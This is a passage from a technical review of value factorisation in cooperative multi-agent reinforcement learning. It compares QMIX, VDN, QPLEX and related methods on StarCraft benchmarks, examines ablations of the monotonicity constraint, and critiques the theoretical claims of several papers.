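The advantage didn't hold on every map. In the original comparison on corridor, only QMIX with the longer schedule won any battles. Weighted QMIX failed there, but its performance improved greatly after Rashid and colleagues changed the design of its unrestricted network. The function class was already large enough, so the failure must have come from training.

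Such rankings can change with the settings used, as they did on the map 6h_vs_8z. Rashid and colleagues found that only Weighted QMIX learned a good policy there, and only with more exploration. With the later settings from *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks*, QMIX reached 84% on the same map and Weighted QMIX reached 75%.

The strongest evidence for larger function classes comes from learning on fixed data. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang and colleagues trained VDN agents on nine StarCraft maps and saved all their experience, from early random play to their final policies. They then trained new VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX agents on this data without any further play. QTRAN and QPLEX learned well, but VDN did poorly even though VDN agents had generated the data. Each result combines several runs on three separately collected datasets,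 so one unlucky dataset is unlikely to explain the difference.

VDN's additive fit can become unstable when it is trained on a fixed dataset, as in the two-state task described earlier. Agents that collect their own data mostly stay near their current policy, which normally protects VDN from this instability, but a fixed dataset mixes the behaviour of many old policies.

However, the experiment left out QMIX, so it doesn't show that a team needs the full IGM class to learn from fixed data. QMIX's monotonic form might have been enough. The agents also saw the full state, which makes the tasks easier to factor than those in standard SMAC.

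### Learners with no joint value

Agents can do well on SMAC without estimating the value of joint actions. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which each agent learns its own policy and estimates value from its own local information. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. With little tuning, independent PPO matched or beat the leading joint-value methods of the time.

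This result weakens the argument that QMIX does well on SMAC because it represents the joint Q better than VDN does. If agents can win without any joint Q, a high win rate is poor evidence that a method has learned one accurately.

Independence alone doesn't explain the success of independent PPO, though. In the maze tasks of Sunehag and colleagues, independent Q-learners, which also had no joint value, did much worse than additive learners, although the algorithm and tasks differed from those in the PPO experiments. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO copes better with the changes that partners' learning causes in an agent's environment.

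The learning algorithm can matter a lot even when the factoring stays the same. On bane_vs_bane, QMIX had difficulty finding the best policy in 2 million steps, while FACMAC quickly reached a 100% win rate with the same monotonic factoring. But in the continuous predator-prey and robot tasks, FACMAC did about as well as a Q-learning method with the same factoring. Peng and colleagues conclude that the factoring mattered more than the algorithm in those tasks.

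MAPPO lies between independent PPO and methods with a joint Q. Its agents have separate policies, but during training a shared critic can use information from the whole team. The critic estimates the value of a situation instead of the value of each joint action, so it doesn't have to represent how the agents' actions interact. Comparing MAPPO with QMIX therefore varies both the value function and the learning algorithm.

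In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) evaluated independent learners, policy-gradient methods with central critics, and value decomposition on a range of tasks. They also released a shared code base, because results had been hard to compare without common tasks and criteria.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

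The original SMAC scores are now mainly of historical interest. QMIX won at least 90% of battles on all 15 maps in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* when its settings were tuned for each map, so a better method has little room to show an advantage. The battles also begin almost identically, and *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) explains that agents can partly solve the maps while hardly reacting to what they observe.

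*SMACv2* (2022) introduced a replacement for SMAC that generates a new battle each time. According to *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it varies features such as the units' starting positions and health but keeps similar actions and rewards. Agents must therefore respond to each situation, but this doesn't necessarily make the joint values harder to factor.

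On SMACv2, relaxing the monotonicity constraint has produced small gains or mixed results. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that its less restricted method, MRVF, earned slightly more reward than QMIX but had a similar win rate. QPLEX had mixed results in the QFIX experiments described earlier.

Newer designs can beat all the classic factored methods. In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025), VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX all do notably worse than the paper's own method on three SMACv2 scenarios with ten agents per side. The paper attributes this to their rigid ways of splitting the value, but that explanation fits QTRAN and QPLEX less well, because they have much larger function classes than VDN. The new method also factors the value, so its advantage isn't evidence for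 abandoning factoring and may come from how it divides the task among the agents.

Other recent studies compare policy-gradient methods with one another:

- *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that its method, MACA, significantly outperforms MAPPO on SMACv2. It checks the differences with statistical tests, which many earlier papers didn't do.
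- *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trains agents to reach a goal instead of maximising a detailed reward. Its method learns faster than independent PPO and MAPPO. MAPPO ends with the better policy on average in teams of five, and the new method wins more often in teams of ten.

Success on StarCraft and football also transfers poorly to other kinds of teamwork. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) compares well-known methods on a wider range of fully cooperative tasks, including some where the agents see images. Many methods that score highest on StarCraft and football can do worse than standard baselines on these tasks.

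Few of these newer comparisons test factoring directly, even now. *Coordination Matters* (2026) does, by comparing VDN, QTRAN and independent Q-learning with a Q-learner that estimates the value of every joint action without factoring. Such a learner is practical only for small teams. In large teams, ACE is a more demanding baseline for factored learners.

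## Ablation experiments that remove the monotonicity constraint

QPLEX and Weighted QMIX differ from QMIX in more than how tightly they restrict the joint Q, so their lower scores on tuned StarCraft maps are weak evidence about the restriction itself. An *ablation* tests it more directly by changing only one component of an algorithm, so any difference in results must come from that component, apart from luck and tuning. Removing the monotonicity constraint only requires deleting the absolute value that keeps the mixing weights non-negative. The network keeps the same layers and number of parameters.

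QMIX also relies on the monotonicity constraint to find the best joint action. The constraint ensures that the joint value is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. QMIX uses this property both when agents act and when it estimates the next state's value for the learning target. Without the constraint, the agents' separate choices may not maximise the joint value in either step. A poor result could therefore mean that the larger function class is harder to learn, or only that the algorithm can no longer find the maximum.

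Actor-critic methods avoid this ambiguity. Separate policy networks choose the actions and the critic only evaluates them, so the critic can be nonmonotonic without disrupting action selection.

### Critics without the constraint

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports this test for two actor-critic methods. The first, the paper's own RIIT, uses QMIX's mixing network as its critic and updates the policies in the direction that raises the critic's output. RIIT averaged 84% on the paper's hard tasks, the best score among the policy-based methods tested. Removing the absolute value made it significantly worse, both on SMAC and in a continuous predator-prey task where the prey flees from the nearest predator.

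The second method, VMIX, mixes values of situations instead of actions. Each agent estimates how good its own situation is, and the mixing network combines these estimates into a team value. The policies then learn from whether outcomes were better or worse than that value predicted. On SMAC, VMIX also learned more slowly without the monotonicity constraint.

Each experiment had five runs. The paper presents the results as learning curves without quantifying the gaps between them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. It also doesn't report tuning the settings separately for the unconstrained versions, so those versions may have been at a disadvantage.

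The VMIX result is especially informative because VMIX's team value doesn't depend on the agents' current actions. The constraint therefore doesn't limit how those actions can interact, so it can't have helped VMIX by matching the way they combine in these battles. It hardly limits the team value either, provided that the mixing network keeps QMIX's bias term, which can be any function of the state. The constraint probably made the network easier to train, which fits the paper's explanation that it shrinks the search space. The RIIT result is harder to interpret because RIIT's policies learn from gradients that pass through the mixing network, and removing the constraint may make those gradients less steady.

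Peng and colleagues ran a similar ablation on FACMAC, the actor-critic method with a monotonic critic. Without the constraint, FACMAC did about as well on easy SMAC maps but significantly worse on harder ones. In continuous predator-prey with three predators and one prey, the two versions performed similarly. This differs from the RIIT result on the same kind of task, so the constraint's effect on such tasks may depend on the algorithm or its settings.

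Peng and colleagues then changed the predator-prey task to make its values nonmonotonic. Neither FACMAC with the monotonicity constraint nor MADDPG, whose unfactored critic has no such constraint, learned anything useful. Only the unconstrained factored critic learned to capture the prey. The constraint clearly hurt performance in this task, but removing the factoring as well did not help.

*NQMIX* (2021) adds an actor to QMIX and tests a version that keeps QMIX's mixing network but drops the absolute value. This version learned faster than QMIX on one StarCraft map and did worse on another. The comparison changes two things at once, since ordinary QMIX has no actor.

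### What the QMIX papers isolate

Rashid and colleagues included ablations in the original QMIX paper and added more in the 2020 journal version. All their versions of QMIX keep the non-negative weights, so these experiments don't test the monotonicity constraint. They show which other parts of the mixing network matter:

| Version | Change | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| VDN-S | Adds a term that depends on the state to VDN's sum | Is knowing the state enough? |
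| QMIX-NS | Mixing weights no longer depend on the state | Must the mixing adapt to the state? |
| QMIX-Lin | Replaces the mixing network with a weighted sum | Must the mixing be nonlinear? |
| QMIX-2Lin | Keeps two layers but removes the nonlinearity between them | Does the second layer help for another reason? |

In the two-step game, QMIX and QMIX-NS earn the best payoff of 8, while VDN-S and QMIX-Lin earn 7, as the theory predicts. VDN-S and QMIX-Lin can use the state, but within any one state they are still additive, so they undervalue the joint action worth 8, just as VDN does.

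The StarCraft results are harder to interpret. In the 2018 experiments, which used 20 runs per method, nonlinear mixing wasn't necessary with three identical marines. On two maps with mixed unit types, QMIX needed both the state and nonlinear mixing to do well, and QMIX-NS did at most slightly better than VDN.

The 2020 ablations used three maps on which QMIX had a large lead over VDN: 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. QMIX-Lin matched QMIX on 3s5z but fell behind on the other two. This seems to show that the team needed a nonlinear joint Q, but Rashid and colleagues plotted the mixing QMIX had learned and found it almost linear for most of each battle.

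QMIX-2Lin resolved the contradiction. Two consecutive linear layers still produce a weighted sum, so within a given state QMIX-2Lin can represent exactly the same functions as QMIX-Lin. Yet it recovered most of QMIX's advantage, performing slightly worse than QMIX on 2c_vs_64zg. In a separate test on fixed, randomly generated data, the two-layer linear network also reduced its error faster than the single-layer one. The second layer therefore helped mainly by making gradient training more effective.

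The same experiments include a second result that the function class does not predict. QMIX-NS can represent everything that VDN-S can, but on 3s5z it did very poorly, while VDN-S did better than plain VDN. A change in win rate after an ablation therefore doesn't by itself show whether a task needs a particular kind of function.

Rashid and colleagues also tested whether QMIX outperforms VDN only because it is larger. Widening or deepening VDN's agent networks helped, and an extra layer helped greatly on MMM2, but VDN still performed worse than QMIX.

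Another experiment tested factoring itself by replacing COMA's critic with one utility network per agent and an unconstrained mixing network. This had little effect on COMA's performance, and giving the mixing network the state made results worse on one of the two maps. So a factored critic is not always better than an unfactored one, despite its success in FACMAC.

### Learners that choose greedily

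Losing consistency can greatly reduce performance in methods without a separate actor. *QFree* (2023) describes a value-based method that uses a penalty to keep the agents' individual choices consistent with the joint Q. Without the penalty, the team sometimes failed to learn any cooperation and ended with a win rate of zero.

A softer version of the monotonicity constraint has done better than the strict one in some cases. In *QR-MIX*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2020) let the mixing weights be negative but penalise the network whenever the joint value falls as a utility rises. Their method also learns a distribution of returns instead of a single average. To isolate the effect of the constraint, they compared QR-MIX with a version that also learns this distribution but forces the weights to be non-negative. The soft penalty did significantly better on MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On 3s_vs_5z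 the strict version learned faster, but both ended at a similar level.

The same first author led the later work on RIIT, which favoured the strict constraint. The two studies used very different settings. The 2020 experiments used the standard QMIX settings of the time, with which QMIX won 1% of its battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and QR-MIX won 27%. Later tuning raised QMIX's win rate on that map well above 27%. A looser constraint may help only poorly tuned learners.

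*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu et al., AAAI 2026), by a different group, goes further by removing the constraint from QMIX entirely while the agents still choose greedily by their own utilities. It first tests this on two one-move games for two agents. One is the 8/−12 game with its best payoff raised from 8 to 12. In the other, the team earns 12 if both agents choose A, 10 if at least one chooses C, and 0 otherwise.

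With ε-greedy exploration, the unconstrained network learned every entry of both payoff tables to one decimal place, and its utilities selected the best joint action, (A, A). Ordinary QMIX chose joint actions worth 0 in the first game and 10 in the second. These games have no next state, so the learning target is just the payoff, and the comparison isolates the constraint well.

A method didn't have to drop the IGM condition to succeed, however. QTRAN also recovered both tables, and QPLEX chose (A, A) in both, although many of its other values were far off, such as −790 instead of 10 for one joint action in the second game. QPLEX can represent both tables because each has a single best entry, so its errors must come from training, not from the structural constraint that Hu and colleagues blame. Perhaps mostly greedy agents rarely try the joint actions that it gets wrong.

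For longer tasks, Hu and colleagues made two more changes. First, they replaced QMIX's usual learning target, which is unreliable without the constraint. The new method uses the joint action the team actually took next, as in the standard algorithm SARSA, and averages over targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. Second, they added a curiosity reward. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and another learns to predict them. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the prediction error serves as a bonus for reaching those states.

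With all three changes, the method clearly beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on the StarCraft maps 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and in three Google Research Football scenarios. Each result averages five runs. The paper suggests that the advantage comes from removing the constraint, but the ablations in its appendix show that this change was harmful by itself:

| Mixing network | Target | Curiosity reward | Result on SMAC |
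|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Q-learning | no | ordinary QMIX |
| Constrained | SARSA-style | no | no consistent gain over QMIX |
| Constrained | Q-learning | yes | no consistent gain, and often slower learning |
| Unconstrained | Q-learning | no | very poor on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| Unconstrained | SARSA-style | yes | better than QMIX on the three main maps |

The three changes therefore work in combination, but none works alone. The appendix doesn't report the unconstrained network with only one of the two additions, so we can't tell whether it needs both. The baselines in the main comparison seem to have had neither. This may not matter much for QMIX, since neither addition consistently helped it, but there is no such check for QPLEX or QTRAN.

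On two other maps, removing the constraint brought no advantage even with the additions. The method learned more slowly than QMIX on 5m_vs_6m before reaching a similar win rate, and slightly more slowly on MMM2. These results and the ablations appear in the longer version of the paper but not in the conference version.

### The saddle-point theory is wrong

Hu and colleagues explain their success with the instability result mentioned earlier. It concerns *zero-loss* solutions of a one-move game, meaning solutions whose joint Q matches every payoff exactly. The paper's third theorem, which is false, states that when agents choose almost greedily, every zero-loss solution whose utilities select the wrong joint action is a *saddle point*, where the loss falls in at least one direction, so training can escape.

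The loss in their analysis is

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf a} \mu(\mathbf a)\,\big(y(\mathbf a) - Q(\mathbf a)\big)^2$$

where $y(\mathbf a)$ is the payoff and $\mu(\mathbf a)$ is the probability that the agents choose joint action $\mathbf a$. This probability depends on the utilities, so changing the utilities changes the weights. But a weighted sum of squares can't be negative, and at a zero-loss solution it is exactly zero. Every zero-loss solution is therefore a global minimum, whether or not the agents' choices are consistent with it. There is no direction in which the loss can fall.

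Calculating the curvature gives the same answer. In any direction $v$ in the space of utilities, the second derivative at a zero-loss solution is

$$2\sum_{\mathbf a} \mu(\mathbf a)\,\big(v \cdot \nabla Q(\mathbf a)\big)^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

All the terms that describe changes in $\mu$ disappear because they are multiplied by prediction errors, and those errors are zero.

The first game is an example. We can leave out C, which duplicates B, and give each agent a utility of −1 for A and 0 for B. The mixing function $12x + 12y + 36xy$ then gives 12 when both choose A, −12 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. These values fit the payoffs exactly, but both agents prefer B and earn 0. Even with random sampling, training stays at this solution because every sampled error, and therefore every update, is zero.

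The appendix of Hu and colleagues never derives the negative curvature. It states that a second-order expansion gives a value of roughly

$$-\frac{C}{\tau}\,\big[y(\mathbf g') - y(\mathbf g)\big]$$

where $C$ is a positive constant, $\tau$ controls how random the agents' choices are, $\mathbf g$ is their current greedy joint action, and $\mathbf g'$ is the result of one agent switching to its part of the best joint action. A term like this would make sense if the loss rewarded high payoffs, but it only measures how well the network predicts them.

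The proof then assumes that the single switch improves the payoff, which isn't true in either of the paper's games. In the first game, switching one agent from (B, B) lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. In the second, switching one agent from (C, C) leaves the payoff at 10. So even if the formula were correct, it wouldn't show that these solutions are unstable.

The companion theorem, which states that consistent solutions are stable, doesn't help explain the results. Under the paper's assumptions, the correct curvature formula implies that inconsistent zero-loss solutions are stable in the same sense.

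The analysis also describes a different learning algorithm from the one in the experiments. Its gradient includes the effect of the utilities on the data, which would push agents away from joint actions whose payoffs the network predicts badly. The experiments use ordinary Q-learning, which treats stored experience as fixed and adjusts only the predictions. Even a valid proof about the first algorithm wouldn't automatically apply to the second.

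The experiments on the two games still show that training can reach the right solution without a monotonicity constraint. A better explanation would have to describe the path training takes, because the zero-loss solutions are all stable. For instance, the agents' greedy actions may keep changing while the fit is poor, and the fit may tend to become exact only after the agents have settled on the best joint action. Nobody has proved this, and it would depend on the starting weights and the exploration schedule.

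In tasks with many steps, the targets also change as the network learns, so the one-move analysis doesn't apply directly. Hu and colleagues suggest that their method improves slowly at first in football because it passes near saddle points. That explanation has no support, since the theorem fails. A simpler possible explanation is that the team rarely scores until it has learned to complete an attack.

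### How far the two papers disagree

The evidence in *Beyond Monotonicity* and *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* conflicts less than their conclusions do. In both papers, removing the constraint alone hurts performance on StarCraft, and Peng and colleagues found the same on harder maps. The two papers disagree on whether a different training method can make the unconstrained network better than the constrained one.

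The SARSA-style targets can't account for the difference by themselves. RIIT already trains its critic on the joint action that the team took next, and some of its targets span several steps, yet it still did better with the constraint. Such targets may matter more for a greedy learner, because its usual target relies on the consistency that the constraint guarantees. With these targets, however, the network partly learns the value of outdated behaviour, because some stored episodes come from older, worse policies and Hu and colleagues don't correct for this. The new targets also don't let the network represent more functions. As Rashid and colleagues point out about an earlier method that gave QMIX similar targets, only the mixing weights determine the function class.

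Exploration is a more promising explanation. An unconstrained network can assign almost any value to joint actions it has rarely seen, so it may need more varied data than a constrained one. In preliminary tests by Hu and colleagues, more exploration consistently helped the unconstrained network but not QMIX. The method with the curiosity reward also explores in a way that RIIT and VMIX did not. However, that reward is for unfamiliar states rather than unfamiliar joint actions, so it would have no effect in a one-move game.

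Tuning could account for much of the remaining difference. Hu and colleagues report that QMIX struggled on their three main maps, but tuned QMIX had already reached a 100% win rate on 3s_vs_5z and corridor. The new method could at best learn faster than tuned QMIX there, not win more often. The unconstrained version of RIIT may have been undertuned in the same way.

The results are harder to reconcile because some come from critics and others from greedy learners. A critic doesn't need the agents' individual greedy actions to maximize the joint value, so removing the constraint should hurt it less than QMIX. Yet the reported success without the constraint on StarCraft comes from a greedy learner, while RIIT, VMIX and FACMAC did worse without it. To find out why, researchers could start from tuned QMIX and test every combination of the constraint, the SARSA-style targets and the curiosity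 reward on the same maps.

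## Analysis of the benchmark tasks: whether they need the missing functions

Factored learners may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks rarely involve functions these learners can't represent. The monotonicity constraint would then not hurt performance, and might even help by ruling out useless settings of the mixing network. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument for SMAC.

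### Splitting the reward does not split the value

SMAC's reward consists mainly of points for damaging and killing enemies and a bonus for winning. The paper proposes dividing this reward among the agents. Each agent would get credit for the damage it deals, the agents near a dead enemy would share the points for the kill equally, and the whole team would share the victory bonus. The joint Q is an expected sum of future rewards, so the paper concludes that it can be divided the same way, and that this is why VDN also does well on SMAC.

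The conclusion doesn't follow, because the additive form requires each term to depend on only one agent's action. Dividing the reward does make the joint Q a sum with one term per agent, but each term predicts an agent's future share of the reward, which can depend on what every agent does now.

A small battle shows the difference. Two agents face two enemies, X and Y, with 12 health each. An attack removes 6 health, and the team earns 1 point for each unit of health removed. After the agents attack, each surviving enemy kills a different agent, chosen at random. The first attacks always earn 6 points each, so the immediate reward divides perfectly. But if both agents attack X, only Y can shoot back, and the surviving agent removes another 6 health before it dies. If they attack different enemies, both enemies survive and kill both agents. Without discounting, the joint Q is

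| | Agent 2 attacks X | Agent 2 attacks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 attacks X | 18 | 12 |
| Agent 1 attacks Y | 12 | 18 |

This is the matching payoff on a different scale, so neither the additive nor the monotonic form can represent it. The example is also close to what SMAC tests, since concentrating fire on one enemy at a time is one of the main skills its battles require.

In a long battle, one badly aimed shot may hardly change the final return, so an additive function could still predict the return accurately. But an agent could choose badly, because its gain from choosing one target over another is also small. If its partner's choice changes the sign of this gain, the agent's ranking of the targets reverses, even if the gain and the change in it are small compared with the return. Each mistake would reduce the return only slightly, but the agent could repeat it at every step.

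### The definition of a purely cooperative task

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* tries to generalize the argument by defining *purely cooperative* tasks, which it says monotonic mixing networks can represent. Such a task must meet two conditions. First, every state must have a group of agents for which the joint Q rises whenever their utilities rise and the other agents' utilities stay fixed. Second, a rise in one agent's utility must never lower another's.

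A task has rewards and transitions but no utilities, which exist only after someone chooses how to factor the joint Q. The definition gives poor results under either natural way of factoring it.

Suppose first that each utility depends only on its own agent's action, as in QMIX. Then one agent's switch can't change another agent's utility, so every task meets the second condition. The first condition is too weak to guarantee that a monotonic function can represent the task, because the group can leave out agents whose ranking of actions depends on what others do. In the earlier table, agent 2's action Y yields 5, 4 and 7 against agent 1's actions A, B and C, while X yields 1, 3 and 6. Y is always better, so agent 2 alone is a suitable group and the task counts as purely cooperative. But agent 1's ranking of A and B reverses when agent 2 switches from Y to X, so no monotonic function can represent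 the table.

A utility could also be defined as an agent's share of the team's value, as in the proposed division of SMAC's reward. If the shares are equal, they rise and fall together, so every cooperative task is purely cooperative, including the paper's counterexample, the game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0. But agents can't use these shares to choose actions independently, because each share depends on the partners' actions.

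### Counting weights is not counting functions

The paper's second argument is that the monotonicity constraint should speed up learning by shrinking the space of possible solutions. The constraint halves the range of each mixing weight, so with $N$ weights the space should shrink by a factor of $2^N$. For five agents and one hidden layer of 32 units, the mixing network has 192 weights, and the factor is about $6 \times 10^{57}$.

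This counts settings of the weights, many of which produce the same function. If a weighted sum multiplies agent 1's utility by −2, we can get the same joint Q by reversing the sign of the utility and multiplying by 2. When the sum's weights are fixed, the constraint therefore rules out half the range of every weight but no functions. It does rule out functions when the network has a nonlinear hidden layer, but we can't tell how many from the number of weights. Doubling the width of the hidden layer would square the supposed reduction, even though the wider network can represent more monotonic functions.

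Training adjusts the hypernetworks that produce the mixing weights rather than adjusting the weights directly. The absolute value is applied only to the final outputs, so the hypernetworks' parameters can take any value.

A 2023 version of *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* simplifies the argument to a weighted sum with one weight per agent, the case where reversing signs undoes the saving. It also acknowledges that the best solution may lie outside the restricted space and advises researchers to design approximately monotonic rewards.

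Counting the possible orders of payoffs, as in the section on proofs, gives a better version of the argument. With four agents and two actions each, only about one order in 778,000 is monotonic, so the constraint excludes almost all of them. This helps only if the task's values fit one of the remaining orders, or nearly do. The argument also can't explain why the constraint helped VMIX, whose team value doesn't depend on the agents' current actions.

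### Changing the task changes the result

Although these arguments fail, the structure of the task does matter. In an appendix, *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* takes the 8/−12 game with its best payoff raised to 12, which QMIX gets wrong, and replaces −12 with −0.5. The best joint action stays the same, and QMIX then finds it.

The new payoffs still aren't monotonic, because A remains the worse reply to B, but the error is now tiny. The best monotonic fit gives the correct value of 12 to the best joint action and −0.25 to the other eight, for a total squared error of 0.5. QMIX learned 12 and −0.3. So a function class can approximate a task's payoffs very well even when it can't represent them exactly. Changing the rewards this way is safe only if the original penalty is unimportant, since agents trained on the new rewards would underestimate the harm of failing to coordinate.

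Predator-prey experiments support the same conclusion. Removing the constraint hurt RIIT on a continuous task that, according to the 2023 version of the paper, gives 10 points if one predator touches the prey and nothing otherwise. This variant has no penalty for attacking alone, although the post introduces predator-prey as an example of relative overgeneralisation. When Peng and colleagues made a similar task nonmonotonic, only the unconstrained factored critic learned to catch the prey.

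Researchers have also built tasks on which other methods outperform the standard factored forms. On Box Jump, a new environment with many agents, *PairVDN* did better than VDN and QMIX. But PairVDN also searches for the best joint action instead of having each agent choose its own action independently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the function class.

### Games in which every update stays additive

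Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022), in *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define suitable tasks without referring to utilities. Each agent $i$ has a local state $s_i$, and the full state $s$ consists of all the local states. A game is *decomposable* if both its rewards and its transition probabilities are sums over agents:

$$R(s,\mathbf a) = \sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,\mathbf a) = \sum_i F_i(s' \mid s_i,a_i)$$

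For example, the environment might pick one agent at random at each step and let only that agent's action determine the next state.

They prove that these are the only games in which the Q-learning target is additive for every possible current Q and every discount factor. If the reward and transition probabilities are additive, the target is too, because it is the reward plus a weighted sum of transition probabilities. Conversely, suppose the target is always additive. When the discount factor is zero, the target is just the reward, so the reward must be additive. We can then choose a Q whose best value is 1 in one next state and 0 in all others. With a nonzero discount factor, the target is now the reward plus the discounted probability of reaching that state, so this probability must be additive too.

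Dou and colleagues go too far in concluding that methods such as VDN implicitly assume decomposable rewards and transitions. Suppose two robots move through separate mazes and each earns its own reward. The probability that both reach their exits at the next step is a product, not a sum, so the game isn't decomposable. But the true joint Q is the sum of the two robots' separate values, so VDN can represent it. Their theorem covers every possible Q, including ones that aren't additive, but VDN only computes targets from an additive Q. Those targets stay additive if the reward and the probabilities of each agent's own next local state are additive.

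The small battle fails even this weaker test. Agent 1 survives the first exchange with probability 1/2 if both agents attack the same enemy and 0 otherwise, which is again a matching payoff. Fetch, a maze task from Sunehag and colleagues, comes closer to passing. Each reward comes from one agent picking up or delivering an object, and VDN's learned utilities largely separated the two agents' rewards, but the agents can still get in each other's way.

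For decomposable games, Dou and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short after $K$ rounds of fitting:

$$\mathbb E\,\big|Q^* - Q^{\pi_K}\big| \ \le\ \frac{2\phi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the true optimal joint Q, $Q^{\pi_K}$ is the true value of the learned policy, $\varepsilon$ is the largest fitting error in any round, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The factor $\phi$ is at least 1 and grows as the training data become less representative of the situations that policies can reach. Only the second term vanishes with more rounds. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a fitting error of only 0.01 makes the first term at least 198. No policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 200, so the guarantee is useful only when the fit is almost perfect.

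Dou and colleagues also state that in other games the estimates can converge to the optimum if each round projects them onto the additive class. This can't hold for all games, because additive updates diverge in Wang and colleagues' two-state task.

They concede that decomposable games may be rare in practice, and suggest treating them as a first-order approximation to real tasks. They support this by citing VDN's practical success, which is the result that needs explaining.

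### Any task looks additive near the current policy

The idea of a first-order approximation is still useful, and for discrete actions we can make it exact. Let $\mathbf a^*$ be the agents' current greedy joint action, and consider this additive function:

$$Q(s,\mathbf a^*) + \sum_i \big[Q(s,a_i,\mathbf a^*_{-i}) - Q(s,\mathbf a^*)\big]$$

When all agents see the state, it gives the correct value for $\mathbf a^*$ and for every joint action in which a single agent deviates from $\mathbf a^*$. This holds for any joint Q, however strongly the actions interact. Errors appear only when two or more agents deviate at once.

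Such joint actions are rare in small teams late in training. If each of five agents explores with probability 0.05, at most one of them explores on about 98% of steps. With 27 agents, this falls to about 61%. A small team that has found a good policy can therefore estimate the values it needs with an additive function, even if the task doesn't suit factoring.

The missing functions matter more for finding that policy. In the 8/−12 game, neither agent can improve on (B, B) by switching alone, although both would gain by switching together. An additive function that is exact around (B, B) ranks no joint action above it. So a benchmark suits factored learners if the team can usually reach a good joint action by changing one agent's choice at a time. This may be more common on SMAC because its points for damage reward partial progress.

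### What SMAC requires of its agents

*SMACv2* examines a different property of SMAC: how much agents need to respond to what they see. Its experiments trained MAPPO agents that received only their own ID and the current time step. These agents had to learn a fixed schedule of actions, although training could still use the full state. QMIX agents then attempted the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved this way. The table gives examples of the results:

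| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO does as well as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, 2s3z |
| MAPPO does worse but still wins often | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| QMIX does well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither method learns a good policy | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

A second experiment hid every feature of the state and observations and trained a network to predict QMIX's learned joint Q from the time step alone. The network's error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle, and about 15% at worst. Hiding the features added at most 7 percentage points to the error across the SMAC maps tested, compared with at least 12 on the five-unit maps of the new benchmark.

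These findings explain why one limit on factored learners rarely matters in SMAC. An agent must rank its actions the same way in all states it can't tell apart, which hurts performance only if hidden information often changes the best action. Hidden information seldom does so in tasks that a fixed schedule of actions can win.

They provide much less evidence about how the agents' actions combine. A team could win repeated rounds of the 8/−12 game with a fixed schedule of always choosing A, yet QMIX can't represent that game's payoffs. The prediction experiment can't detect such interactions either, because it uses QMIX's own estimates, which are monotonic by design.

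Tasks that require observations also don't seem more likely to require a larger function class. In the tuned comparison, QMIX had a large lead over VDN on only one of the four maps where fixed schedules failed, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and QPLEX trailed QMIX there. On the randomised maps of *SMACv2*, fixed schedules failed everywhere, but QPLEX still did worse than QMIX on several maps, particularly those with 20 units per side. Either these battles don't require the extra functions QPLEX can represent, or QPLEX has trouble learning those functions.

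Neither experiment varies the partners' current actions, so neither measures how often an agent's ranking of its own actions reverses when its partners act differently. A direct test could start from mid-battle states and try every combination of two agents' actions while the other agents follow a trained policy. Playing out the rest of the battle many times for each combination would estimate the joint values without a factored network. The estimates would show how often rankings reverse and how much reward depends on those reversals.

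## Error analysis: limited data, bias and variance

When data are scarce, a factored learner may be more accurate than an unfactored one, even if the task needs functions that the factored learner can't represent. Its representation error is fixed, but it has far fewer numbers to estimate. This is the *bias-variance trade-off*.

### The trade-off in a one-move game

Suppose each payoff contains noise with variance $s$, and the data consist of $N$ plays divided evenly among $K$ joint actions. Each entry in an unfactored table is the average of $N/K$ payoffs, so its error variance is $sK/N$.

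A least-squares fit with $p$ free numbers projects these averages onto a $p$-dimensional subspace of the $K$-dimensional space of tables. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the projection keeps a fraction $p/K$ of it. That leaves an average variance of $sp/N$ per entry. Adding the representation error $B$ gives

$$\text{expected squared error} = B + \frac{sp}{N}$$

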